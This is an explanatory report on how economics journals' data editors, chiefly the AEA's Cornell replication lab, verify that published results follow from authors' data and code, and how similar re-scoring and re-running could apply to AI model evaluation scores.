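# Journal data editors and computational replication checks as a precedent for verifying AI evaluations

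## What does it mean to re-run a reported result?

A computational replication check tests whether the numbers in a research paper follow from the paper's data and code. Someone other than the author runs the author's programs on the author's data and compares the output with the tables in the paper. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur 2026) draws on 12 journals in those fields. Most of them have a data editor, who enforces the journal's data and code policy and has these checks done before publication. Machine learning conferences have tried looser versions, with checklists and volunteers.

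Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also publish numbers, mostly from tests they ran on their own models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The developer that wants to release a model also decides whether it is safe enough, which they call a structural conflict of interest. They add that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test.

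### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Take an invented study. An economist has survey answers from 3,000 workers and wants to know how wages rise with schooling. She fits the equation

log(wage) = a + b × (years of schooling) + c × (years of work experience) + error

and reports b = 0.080. Among workers with equal experience, then, one more year of schooling goes with a wage about 8% higher. This is a claim: one reported finding that somebody can check by itself.

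A computational reproduction, or reproduction for short, repeats the original analysis on the original data to obtain a reported result again. A push-button reproduction takes little more than running the supplied code. Suppose an economist reports a result of 0.080 from 3,000 records, and a second economist runs the same program on the same records. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) says that in many cases the results should agree almost to the last digit. But the second economist might get 0.074 because the first deleted some duplicate records after typing up the table. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) call a reproduction precise if every statistic behind the claim matches the printed value, including the sample size and the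 p-value, and approximate if the statistics are within 15% of the originals and p-values are within 0.05. Since 0.074 is 7.5% below 0.080, the reproduction would count as approximate if the claim's other statistics were also within these limits.

A robustness check starts with the same 3,000 records and makes reasonable changes to the analysis. The second economist leaves out the best-paid 1% of workers, adds a control for region, and gets 0.055. Neither economist has made a mistake, because the estimate depends on choices about which competent people differ. The Max Planck Society's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026) describes a project in which nearly 500 analysts examined the same datasets and frequently reached different conclusions. Brodeur's teams ran checks of this kind, changing control variables, samples, outcome measures and statistical methods.

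A replication tests the same claim with new data. Somebody might interview another 3,000 workers and get 0.065. The difference from the original result might come from chance in who answered, a change in the labour market, or a flaw in the first study, and nobody can tell which from the new number alone. Replications often fail. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), new data gave a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of 274 claims. The 123 failures do not show that anybody misreported anything.

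The National Academies found that disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Economists add to the confusion by calling a set of files meant for reproduction a "replication package."

### What a replication package contains

For the wage study, the package would hold the raw survey file, the program that cleans it, the cleaned file used in the regression, and the regression program. Because the author collected the answers herself, the February 2026 version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* also requires her to supply the questionnaire, the details of how she selected respondents, and any code that ran the survey. The association's data editor checks each package against this policy before the journal accepts the paper.

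A document called the README explains how the files fit together. In it, the author states where the data came from and how much money and time someone else would need to get them. She also lists the software versions, hardware and expected running time, gives the steps in order, and says which program produces which table. The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your files for verification* also asks for the results a user should expect and where to find them. The AEA strongly encourages a master script, a program that runs all the others in sequence. With these materials, a checker can trace 0.080 from the printed table to the code that computed it, and then to the survey answers.

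### The parts behind one evaluation score

An evaluation report is a developer's published account of tests on a model, usually part of a longer document called a system card. It contains very different kinds of claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests related to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to its own increased uncertainty after recent incidents. Nobody can re-run a judgement like that, but re-running a benchmark score is more feasible because a definite procedure produces it.

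Terminal-Bench, for example, is a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. One task, which Vals AI reprints, is to train a text classifier on customer reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private test set. According to the summary *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on the benchmark's second version.

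To know what that 82% refers to, a reader first needs the model version, and a product name may not be enough. OpenAI warns in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model, that output in the research environment may differ slightly from output in ChatGPT because the system prompts and tools differ. A score can also mix two models. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with safety refusals causing 20.9% of trials to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

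The task set also has versions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 each had 89 tasks, but the maintainers had fixed 28 of them in version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks.

Another part of the setup is the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. Mythos Preview ran in a harness called Terminus-2, with time limits and a budget of one million tokens (fragments of words) per task. The choice of harness can change a score by several points. R&D World reports OpenAI's own figure of 88.0 for GPT-5.5, but figures of about 81 to 83 for the same model on the harness that Anthropic used. The setup also includes the wording of the instructions. For one coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking it, among other things, to avoid needless test files and follow each project's conventions.

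Mythos Preview attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, and the 82% is the average over all 445 attempts. Other scores instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. If every task carried the same 12% chance of failure and attempts were independent, four attempts would leave 0.12⁴, or 0.02%, of tasks unsolved. The reported figure is 0.8%, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in a few hard tasks.

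The grader scores each attempt. For the classifier task, a short program can check file size and accuracy. For free text, developers often use another AI model. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade answers on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark.

What remains is arithmetic. Each attempt leaves a transcript, the stored record of what the model received and what it did. The grader turns each transcript into a mark, and the score is

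score = (sum of marks) ÷ (number of tasks × attempts per task).

If every mark is one or zero, 82% of 445 means about 365 passes. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so their percentages are not the share of tasks completed. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is a partial-credit score.

### Re-scoring and running the model again

Set beside the wage study, the parts line up as follows.

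| Wage study | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| The workers who answer | The model version |
| Questionnaire, selection of respondents, survey software | Task set, prompts, tools, harness, number of attempts |
| Survey answers (the data) | Transcripts |
| Cleaning and regression programs (the code) | Grader and averaging |
| Coefficient of 0.080 | Score of 82% |

The harness collects the data, as survey software does for an economist. It can be mistaken for part of the analysis code because it is also software, but the analysis starts only once the transcripts exist.

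Re-scoring means grading the stored transcripts again without running the model. With the original grader this is a reproduction in the economist's sense, and with a different but reasonable grader it is a robustness check. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, supports both. It writes a log of every test, which records the model and its settings along with each task's input, output, target answer and score, according to the institute's *Log Files*. The institute's *Scoring Workflow* gives a one-line command that re-scores a log with the original grader or another one.

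Re-scoring gives exact agreement when the grader is a fixed set of rules. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read medical prescriptions, reports identical values for every record in a batch that its developers scored twice. *RAMP* (2026) reports that all 16,140 model decisions matched when recomputed from the saved scores of 23 runs. In both cases researchers checked their own files, so the results show that exact agreement is possible but give little evidence of how often an outsider would find it.

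A re-run may match the reported result less exactly when an AI does the grading. Shi (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, had the same AI judge score the same records twice, and the counts behind the scores typically changed by one. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of AI-made slide decks for banks, found that changing the judge, or just the session, could change the score of an unchanged deck. Re-scoring with an AI grader therefore requires either a stated tolerance for differences or a record of the grader's original verdicts.

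Running a model again differs from re-running the wage study, because the economist's 3,000 records stay the same while a model produces new data each time. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), 11 models each had up to three attempts to work out the structure of the same 19 instruction files. On average, repeated runs of one model on one file shared only 22% of the elements they named between them, and in 30 of 196 cases they shared none. The task was open-ended, and pass-or-fail marks would presumably vary less. Hardware can also contribute to the variation. *RAMP* reports that the measured effect of a change in answer format was −14.4 percentage points in one run of a small model and −20.2 in another run that used a different processor and numerical precision, though the image preprocessing differed too.

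By the definitions above, a fresh run of an AI evaluation is a replication, though an unusually close one, because the same model answers the same questions again. An economist can rarely have the same respondent repeat a questionnaire, but a developer can re-run an evaluation with one command. This is probably why people speak of "reproducing" a benchmark score when they mean a new run.

A mismatch means something different when the model is run again than when the original transcripts are re-graded. With 445 independent attempts and a score of 82%, the standard error is at most √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 445), about 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between two such runs has a standard error of up to 2.6 points. A second run that scored 79% would therefore be unremarkable, but if a rule-based grader gave 79% on the original transcripts, the three-point difference would need an explanation other than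 chance. A fresh run also requires that the model still be available, and the study of instruction files mentions one that nobody can query any more.

### Accurate reporting and valid conclusions

A successful reproduction shows that the author reported the result accurately. Miske and colleagues stress that it does not show the finding is correct, since the design may be confounded or the author may have picked the best of many analyses. The 0.080 coefficient might reproduce to the last digit even though children of richer parents both stay in school longer and find better jobs, in which case it includes some of the parents' influence as well as the effect of schooling. A failed reproduction does not show that a finding is wrong either, since the checker may have had the wrong version of the data.

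Evaluation reports are still worth checking for accuracy, because they contain ordinary slips. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the change log corrects a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 replaces a figure that showed scores from the wrong test set and corrects a statement about which data the model had trained on. Re-scoring would not have caught the training-data error.

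Even a perfect re-scoring can miss other problems. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes Anthropic on an airline-booking test whose expected answer was to refuse to change a basic economy ticket. The model found a legitimate way to make the change by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flight. A grader that follows the expected answer will mark this as a failure every time. Selection of results is harder to detect. OpenAI states that the scores on its Astra page are the maximum at any effort setting. Someone who received only the transcripts behind those scores would confirm each one but learn nothing about the settings that did worse.

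ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen the older flaws before, OpenAI built a second set using flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The newer tasks may be harder, so the gap does not measure how much prior exposure helped. Re-scoring the original transcripts would return 100% whether or not it helped.

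## What does a journal data editor check before publication?

The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes eight journals, including the *American Economic Review*, and its Data Editor says no other journal or society verifies papers on a larger scale. It began in 2004 by requiring only that authors supply their data and code, which *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) describes as highly innovative at the time. But the journals did not run the code. More packages became available, and many of them still failed to produce the printed results.

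In 2018 the AEA appointed Lars Vilhuber, an economist at Cornell University, as its first Data Editor, and he still holds the post. He set up the LDI Replication Lab, named after Cornell's Labor Dynamics Institute, where trained undergraduates run the authors' code before the journal gives a paper final acceptance. The Lab started slowly in September 2019 and now handles about 400 articles a year, according to a cumulative summary by the Data Editor. Most published figures on the Lab come from Vilhuber and his staff, whom the AEA pays. These figures are a good guide to the procedure but weaker evidence of how well it works.

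### Conditional acceptance and deposit

Suppose an AEA journal has conditionally accepted the invented wage study after refereeing and revision. Its table still shows the coefficient of 0.080, which the author typed in before she deleted some duplicate records.

She now uploads her replication package as a draft, usually to the AEA's repository at the data archive openICPSR, where the Data Editor can open drafts before they are public. She also sends the editorial office her manuscript and a form on which she states where the package is and whether it leaves out any data. Once the office confirms that everything is there, it assigns the manuscript to the Lab, and the notification email opens a ticket in the Lab's task-tracking system.

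The package must meet 15 requirements, which the American Economic Association takes from a standard that several economics journals share. Some go beyond what a person would need to rerun the code and get 0.080. The author must cite every dataset, as she would cite an article, and give each variable a meaningful name or description. She must attach a licence that lets other people use the files for replication. If she had run a randomised trial, she would have had to register it. She must include the code that cleans the raw data even if she cannot publish the raw data themselves. A promise to send data "upon request" is generally not enough if she would approve the requests herself.

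The American Economic Association (AEA) also has fussier rules, such as one against zipped files, which it sends back. Its latest policy revision, in February 2026, was modest. The AEA said in its *Member Announcement* that the revision was meant to clarify what authors must archive and when the association may adjust the requirements.

### What the student reads before running anything

According to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*, a guide for the Lab's students, a supervisor then assigns the case based on its complexity, which software the available students know, and how urgent it is, for instance because an author will soon come up for tenure. This is a change from 2022, when Vilhuber and colleagues wrote that each new case went to the next available student regardless of skill.

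The student creates a repository for the manuscript and copies the author's programs into it, but not the data. The repository tracks changes to the author's code and the Lab's reports from one round to the next. The student writes the report from a template called REPLICATION.md. In most cases since the end of January 2024, the report has started as two files, Part A for the documents and Part B for running the code, which the student later merges.

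In Part A, the student reads the README, the manuscript and the list of files without running any code. She checks whether the README is complete and clear enough to work from, whether the Lab can get all the data, and whether it has the software and hardware to run the code or could get them in a reasonable time. The Lab tells students that they are only the README's first readers and should judge it on behalf of a researcher who will want to use the files years later.

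Assessing the data is one of the longest tasks, because some papers combine several dozen sources. The student checks where the data came from even when every file is in the package. For the wage study, she would want to know who ran the survey, when, and how someone else could obtain the same data. Without this information, the code may still run on a file named survey_final.csv, but nobody could tell whether the file holds the data that the article describes.

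The data editor also looks for missing programs. Vilhuber and colleagues report that packages surprisingly often lack a significant part of the code. Sometimes the missing code affects only an appendix, but in other cases the author has left out the data cleaning or a key part of the analysis.

The student can then take the preliminary report to one of the Lab's twice-weekly meetings with Vilhuber, where the group discusses all open cases. She usually keeps the case. A more experienced student may take it if it requires skills she lacks, or a cooperating outsider may take it if it requires data or computing power the Lab lacks. If nobody at the Lab can access any of the data, nobody runs the code and the report covers only the documents.

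### The run and the comparison

For Part B, the student sets up the software, downloads any data missing from the package, and follows the author's instructions as closely as she can. If the package has a master script, she starts one program and waits. Other packages have dozens of programs that she has to start and watch one by one.

Some steps may have no program at all. Vilhuber and colleagues still often see authors copy numbers from the statistical output into a table by hand, or draw maps by clicking through menus, although a program could do both. The wage study's error came from copying by hand. A program would have updated the table the next time it ran after the duplicates were deleted.

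According to the workflow guide, running the code "almost always involves some debugging". A program might try to save its output in a folder that does not exist, or call an add-on that the author had installed but forgot to list. The student fixes what she can and records each fix in the report. She has no formula for when to stop, so she has to judge whether a manual step is too onerous, and whether a program that has run for much longer than the README predicts is slow or stuck. Students raise these questions at the meetings and propose their own answers, and with experience they settle more of them alone.

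If the debugging takes too long or does not work, the Lab sends the package back. The report describes what the student tried and where it failed, so that the author can correct the problem. The Lab does not rewrite the author's code because it does not see that as a journal's job.

After the code has run, the student compares the output with each table and figure in the manuscript. The Lab expects agreement to the last decimal place, unless the author explains in the README why a user should not expect it. This is much stricter than the 15% margin that Miske and colleagues allowed for an approximate reproduction. The student's run of the wage study gives 0.074, so she reports a discrepancy.

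A strict rule suits this arrangement because an undergraduate with no training in labour economics can see that 0.074 is not 0.080, but would need knowledge of the field to decide whether the difference matters. The rule leaves that decision to the author and, if necessary, the editor. It also requires the author to explain any difference, since she knows whether her method involves random draws and can say so in advance.

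### The report and the repair rounds

The student writes up what she did in enough detail that the author can follow each step. The Lab gives her standard requests to use and trains her to keep the tone positive and dispassionate, because she is writing to people far senior to her. A more experienced student reviews the draft, and then Vilhuber does. The Lab's rules forbid the student from dealing with the author directly.

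The report carries one of four decisions, which the Labor Dynamics Institute defines as follows.

| Decision | What is wrong | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Nothing | The paper goes ahead |
| Accept with changes | Minor points in the manuscript or the package, none of which needs a new run | The author corrects the manuscript during copy-editing |
| Conditional accept | Substantive problems in the manuscript or the package | The author resubmits, and the Data Editor does a full review, possibly with a new run |
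| Revise and resubmit | Problems that cast doubt on the paper's results | The editor, or the referees, may review the paper again |

The wage study would probably get a conditional accept. The author reads the report, remembers the duplicates, and corrects the table and the text to 0.074. The same student handles the resubmission where possible, partly because she already has the data on her computer, and writes a shorter report on the changes.

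The AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next* tells authors that this cycle repeats until the package is acceptable, and that the paper becomes "forthcoming" only then. The AEA publishes the package when it is complete, and the article once it is copy-edited and assigned to an issue. From then on, the package is the version of record, and a separate policy governs changes to it.

If the corrected coefficient had been 0.010, the paper's main finding would no longer have held, and the Data Editor would have considered the fourth decision. The Data Editor never chooses it without first talking to the journal's editor. The Lab describes such cases as extremely rare, and as of 2024 none had led to a final rejection. This may be because most errors are small and authors can fix them, or because an editor who has spent a year or more on a paper is reluctant to drop it. The Lab's account doesn't provide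 enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

Most reports ask the author to improve something, but Vilhuber and colleagues found that the vast majority of manuscripts needed only one round. Most of the changes are quick to make, such as completing the description of how to get the data, adding a missing data citation, or having the code create a missing folder. In the latest year they cover, the Lab received 529 requests to check 415 manuscripts, so 114 requests were for further rounds. If no paper came back more than once, roughly one in four needed a second round.

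The cumulative totals suggest more repeat work. The Data Editor's summary gives 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, or 1.6 each, and says most papers go through no more than two rounds. *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, an April 2025 talk (Vilhuber, 2025), gives 4,440 reports on 2,389 manuscripts, or nearly 1.9 each. The Lab can hardly have taken on another 400 manuscripts and written only 30 more reports, so the two sources must count reports differently. I would not rely much on the exact ratio.

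A case typically spends 10 to 14 days with the student, and the median time to full acceptance was between four and six weeks. Some papers take much longer. The economist Arthur Seibold has published the dates for his article on why so many Germans retire at the normal retirement age. The *American Economic Review* conditionally accepted it in June 2020. He submitted the package in August, the Data Editor asked for revisions in October, and final acceptance came in December. For the first two of those six months, the Lab had nothing to check because Seibold was still preparing the package.

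### Staff, volume and cost

Altogether, 201 undergraduates have worked in the Lab, along with seven graduate students and three pre-doctoral research assistants. About 50 undergraduates work there each year, with 15 to 20 active in a given week. Applicants need some experience with a common statistical package but need not be good programmers. In two recruitment rounds that Vilhuber and colleagues describe, 48 students applied and the Lab picked 21 for training.

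Training takes about 20 hours and includes three practice cases. The first is a made-up article with a single table. Its code needs an add-on that the replication package does not mention, and the student has to download the data herself because the terms of use forbid sharing them. The second is a real article whose package lacks the data cleaning code and the code for some of the figures. It uses MATLAB, which most students are not comfortable using. The third relies on confidential Scandinavian records, so the student writes a full report without running any code. Students then start on the easier real cases.

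The starting wage was $13.45 an hour at the end of 2021, and students could work at most 10 hours a week during term. As a rough estimate, 15 to 20 students working 10 hours a week would work 7,800 to 10,400 hours a year. That is about 19 to 25 hours for each of the 415 manuscripts, including repeat rounds, or $250 to $340 in wages.

The full cost is higher. The American Economic Association's *Agenda for the Annual Business Meeting* (2023) puts spending on the data editor project at $310,000 for 2021, or about $750 per manuscript. More than half therefore probably went on things other than student wages, such as supervision, graduate assistants and the Data Editor's pay. Checking a table against a printout is cheap, and much of the expense seems to come from making sure it is done properly.

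Spending rose from $278,000 in 2019, when the checks began, to $397,481 in 2024, then fell to $373,268 in 2025, according to the American Economic Association's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Information*. The 2025 figure is about $930 per article at 400 articles a year, and roughly 7% of the $5.1 million the association spent on its journals that year. These figures leave out the tuition Cornell waives for the graduate students, the computing time it provides for free, and the authors' own work, which in a case like Seibold's may well exceed the Lab's.

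The Data Editor expects the AEA to cut the budget in the coming years but does not say why. The association ran an operating loss of about $955,000 in 2025, although its investments earned ten times as much.

### Outside archives and in-house teams

Other journals divide the work differently. The *American Journal of Political Science* has used an outside archive, the Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina, to verify its authors' packages. *Management Science* has a data editor with their own team. The AEA's arrangement is between these two, because the Lab is part of a university and works under contract, but the person who runs it also makes the decision for the journals.

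This helps when a case is unclear. If the wage coefficient had fallen to 0.010, the person who had reviewed the student's report could take the matter straight to the journal's editor. An archive would have to explain the problem to someone at the journal who had not followed the run. But an archive's staff have less reason to care whether a particular paper appears on time, so they should find it easier to insist on a correction.

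Vilhuber and colleagues note that the Odum Institute and cascad, a French service that certifies research code, mainly use graduate students and professionals. The AEA instead chose undergraduates because it expected them to be cheaper than a changing group of graduate students and wanted to develop training that other universities could adopt. Vilhuber and colleagues believe the savings have largely materialised, but they give no figures.

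They also doubt that a university could provide the service through a course. A journal needs reports every month or even every week, including during holidays, and students would not produce a steady supply even during term. A course might instead train people for a year-round checking service.

The AEA itself turns to outsiders about a dozen times a year, and they follow its protocol. In his 2025 talk, Vilhuber gave trust, transparency and common methods as the reasons to believe a third party's report. He also described having a computing platform sign the output files together with a record of the run that produced them. This would give readers some evidence of which program produced a number, so they would not have to rely entirely on the person who ran it.

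For most papers, anyone can check the Lab's work by downloading the public package and running it again, and the AEA Data Editor invites people who find a problem to report it. This matters because a single office both writes the reports and decides what counts as a pass.

About ten data editors, mostly from economics and management journals that learned societies support, hold monthly meetings chaired by Vilhuber and issue joint guidance. Nobody funds these meetings, and the AEA cannot spend its money on checks at less prominent journals. Smaller journals can use the shared guidance and a ready-made training course, but they still have to find their own staff.

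### Why authors repair their packages

The check gets most of its force from coming at conditional acceptance, when the author is very close to publication but the journal can still withhold it. The *American Economic Review* received 1,729 submissions in 2022 and publishes 120 to 130 papers a year, so an author who has got that far is very unlikely to withdraw over a missing data citation. Before 2019 the AEA could ask for the same materials, but no one had to show that they worked before the article appeared.

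The timing also keeps the work manageable. If the journal checked packages at submission, it would have about 14 papers to check for every one it now publishes, and most would later be rejected for other reasons. The disadvantage is that referees judge the paper before anyone has run its code. If they recommended the wage study because of the 0.080, they relied on a number that the data do not support.

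In August 2026 the AEA added a different kind of check, earlier in the review process. Rousseau (2026) told members in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that the association's journals will use an AI tool from a company called Refine to look for technical mistakes in papers that have received, or may soon receive, an invitation to revise. Authors see the comments and may address only those they find useful. They face no consequences for ignoring the comments, but their paper will not be published if they ignore the Data Editor's report.

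The Data Editor has never had to use this power in full, since no paper has been finally rejected on his account. In practice, an author faces delay and extra work, and she knows both will continue until the package passes. This makes it easier for her to admit a mistake. She receives the report before publication, when correcting 0.080 to 0.074 takes her a few hours, while the same correction a year later would require a public notice in the journal.

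In 2021 the *Journal of Finance* retracted an article on risk management in financial institutions, two years after publishing it. Vilhuber and colleagues believe that a check before publication would have caught the problem. But they say it is still an open question, including within the AEA, whether checking before publication is the most efficient approach in general.

Because the repair rounds happen before publication, a high success rate among published packages would be weak evidence of how many authors got their numbers right the first time. Somebody who downloads the published wage package will run the corrected code, get 0.074, and find 0.074 in the table. The earlier code and the report on it are in the Lab's repository.

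Vilhuber reports to the association each year on the Lab's work. He also applies the practice to his own work: Vilhuber and Sachdev (2025) deposited the code and data for the 2024 report in the same repository that authors use.

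## How do journals check results built on data they cannot publish?

Suppose the invented wage study used tax records instead of a survey. The tax authority lets the author analyse the records but not share them, so the student at Cornell cannot download them to run the code on. AI developers have a similar problem with model weights and hazardous test questions.

*Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality* (Vilhuber, 2023) discusses nine data sources used in papers that the AEA conditionally accepted between 2019 and 2021. The sources include eBay transactions, Swedish prison records and French customs records. Authors who use such data may leave it out of the published package, but they must follow the rest of the AEA's policy. In almost all of these cases, the data editor tries to get the data himself or find someone else who can.

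The American Economic Association also requires the author to publish contact details for the source of the data, keep her data and code for at least five years, and give reasonable help to anyone who wants to replicate the work. It advises her to make a public archive with the programs and a private one with the confidential data, then unpack both into an empty folder to check that nothing is missing.

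The code can also contain confidential information. *Reproducibility and transparency in academia, and implications for statistical agencies* (Vilhuber, 2025) gives examples such as the names of some variables in US tax databases and the random seed that an author used to anonymise people. Vilhuber advises authors to move such details into a separate, unpublished file. If authors black out the details instead, the program no longer runs, and a later user with permission to see the data has to repair it first.

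### Temporary access for the data editor

The most direct solution is for the data editor to get permission to use the data. He may sign a non-disclosure agreement or a data-use agreement with the tax authority. If the author's licence covers her whole research group, he may be able to join the group during the check. According to the AEA Data Editor, the author can then send the data through a secure upload form or let him log in to her computers. He deletes his copy afterwards.

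Vilhuber signed such agreements for 48 of the manuscripts his team assessed in 2021. In the eBay case, the authors put him in touch with the company and helped arrange the contract, but after that he had unrestricted access that did not depend on them. Once it has access, the Lab can run the code and compare the output with the paper's tables, as it would for any other paper.

If the wage study's author supplies her own copy of the tax records, a match shows only that her code turns that copy into her table. She might have lost some records when she saved it, so the data editor would need a second copy from the tax authority to check that hers is what the authority gave her.

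Sometimes Vilhuber gets no access. For the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, universities outside the European Union must sign legal agreements, and Cornell and the data's owners had failed to agree on terms for more than a year. For the Swedish prison records, he could log in to a remote server, but only from within Europe. He planned to check the results on a trip there, but the trip fell through during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, so he had shown that access was possible but had not checked any of the numbers.

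### A third party who already has access

The data editor may instead ask someone who can already use the data. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires this person to come from outside the association's editorial offices, to have had no part in the project, and to have disclosed any conflicts of interest. The verifier takes the programs from the AEA's copy of the package and relies only on the README for instructions. The verifier's report to the data editor must mention any contact with the author, because a check might succeed with an incomplete package if the author supplied a corrected program or explained a missing step.

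The third party is not always so independent. For a paper on prisons in Mississippi, Vilhuber worked with a graduate student who had access to the data through the author. The check confirmed the results and led to some minor corrections, but he concedes that it was not quite arm's-length. A stronger check used the restricted part of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics holds. The Lab ran the code itself, and someone inside the Bureau also ran it at the Lab's request. This made the check stronger because an employee of the data's owner doesn't need the author's help to get access and has little reason to favour her.

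When a third party runs the check, the data editor usually sees only that person's report and has to trust that they ran the code they were given on the right data.

### Certification inside a secure data centre

France has a standing service for this kind of check. Its secure data centre, CASD, gives accredited researchers access to detailed records from the national statistics institute, the central bank and several ministries. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a trusted third party certify results from such records. Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded cascad, a non-profit agency, for this purpose that year.

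The agency first needs authorisation, notably from the Comité du Secret Statistique, the French committee on statistical confidentiality. According to CASD, the review takes place in a different secure environment from the one the author used. There, a cascad reviewer runs the author's code on a copy of the same raw records, compares all tables and figures with the originals, and notes any discrepancies. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* explains that the partners then seal and archive the environment with the data, code and documentation. If a dispute arises later, an authorised person should be able to see exactly what the reviewer ran.

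If a journal asked for the check, the outside agency that ran it sends its report to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper passes. Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, considers the editor's decision crucial because the agency may not know the standards of the field. The agency promises its best efforts but accepts no liability if the research turns out not to be reproducible.

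The main attraction for journals is that they do not each have to apply for access. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles in 91 journals that used CASD data, and each journal would have needed its own lengthy accreditation to check them. He also cites an estimate he co-authored that 12 leading economics journals could cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330 by sharing one verification team. He has an interest in this conclusion as a founder of cascad, and the estimate comes from a calibration, not from running a shared team.

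Even in a secure centre, the reviewer may not have quite the same data as the author. One paper on French exporters used records the author had obtained privately from the customs agency. By the time the AEA checked it, CASD also held the records, but Vilhuber found that the two extracts differed subtly. A mismatch in the results could therefore come from the data rather than an error by the author. The exercise became partly a replication and robustness check, and the author described the outcome in an appendix.

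### Synthetic data and checks without a run

Some data owners offer artificial files whose variables have the same names and formats as the real ones but invented values. Germany's Institute for Employment Research, for example, routinely provides test data. A researcher can write a program with the test data and send it to the institute, which runs it on the real records and returns output that protects people's privacy.

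A checker who has only the test data can tell whether a program is missing or an add-on is not listed, but she cannot check the coefficient. If the invented wages are unrelated to schooling, correct code might return 0.003, which doesn't help her decide whether the real records give 0.080 or 0.074. More realistic synthetic data might give a number closer to the real one, but she would have to decide how close is close enough. If the institute also runs the code on the real records for her, she gets a reproduction of the result without seeing the data.

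Even if nobody reruns the code, the checker can read it. She can look for the program that produces each table and check that the code drops the observations the article says it drops. She may also have the author's logs, files in which statistical software records each command and its output. The wage study's log would show 0.074, so a careful reader would catch the 0.080 that the author typed into the table. But a log is usually an ordinary text file that anyone can edit, and an honest author can easily send one from an earlier version of the analysis by mistake.

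A signed record of the run would be much harder to fake or mix up. Vilhuber suggests that secure data centres could issue such records as "trusted computing certificates". An author could publish the certificate with her code and output while the data stayed at the centre, though readers would still have to trust the centre.

### Arthur Seibold's pension records

*Reference Points for Retirement Behavior* (Seibold 2021) is an example of a paper that was checked without its code being run. It uses administrative records on all German retirees to estimate how strongly retirements cluster at 644 points where pension benefits change abruptly. Financial incentives alone could not explain the clustering, and the statutory retirement ages had a large effect of their own.

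In a talk, *Data and Replication Policies in Economics*, Seibold (2023) describes how he prepared his replication package between his paper's conditional acceptance in June 2020 and the package's submission in August. He organised his programs, wrote the README and checked how other researchers could get access to the data. He also spent a week at the German State Pension Fund, the only place he could run the full analysis. While preparing the package, he found a small error in his results and reported it to the journal's editor.

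The Lab contacted the data providers and noted in its October report that some datasets, presumably ones Seibold was free to share, were missing from the package. Because the pension records were confidential, the Lab did only a "manual" reproducibility check. The report listed Seibold's programs, together with the results and datasets the checker had looked at.

By Seibold's account, he was the only person who had run the whole analysis on the pension records by the final acceptance in December. The Lab's check could establish that the package was complete and that the code matched the article's description, but not that the code and the records produced the printed estimates. Seibold does not say what his error was, so we cannot tell whether the Lab would have found it by reading. But the requirement to submit a working package gave him a reason to run everything again, and he found the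 mistake himself.

Third parties can get access to some German data. Vilhuber says his team regularly verifies results from German administrative records on pay. The greater obstacle here may have been the need to spend a week at the pension fund, since few third parties would make that trip to check somebody else's paper.

### How many papers take each route

The AEA does not appear to publish a breakdown by route. The 48 manuscripts with signed agreements in 2021 equal about 12% of the 415 that the Lab checked between December 2020 and December 2021. In the same 13 months, the Lab sent 11 manuscripts (just under 3%) to third parties, and not all of these involved confidential data.

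The French route is probably even smaller. Pérignon reports that cascad has done about 80 checks since 2019 for the journals of the AEA and Britain's Royal Economic Society, but says that it now often checks papers whose data can be shared freely. CASD counts more than 30 certifications on its own data, some of which may be for papers outside the AEA's journals.

There seems to be no count of checks that used synthetic data, and there is only a loose upper limit on the number done without running the code. In October 2025, Vilhuber said that the AEA had reviewed around 3,000 articles since 2019 and had run the code for about two thirds of them. That leaves roughly 1,000 articles whose code it did not run, but confidentiality explains only some of these. The AEA Data Editor counts 573 reports on articles in the association's *Papers and Proceedings*, which receive only a cursory review, and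 other papers may have needed too much computing power.

### Which route gives the most assurance

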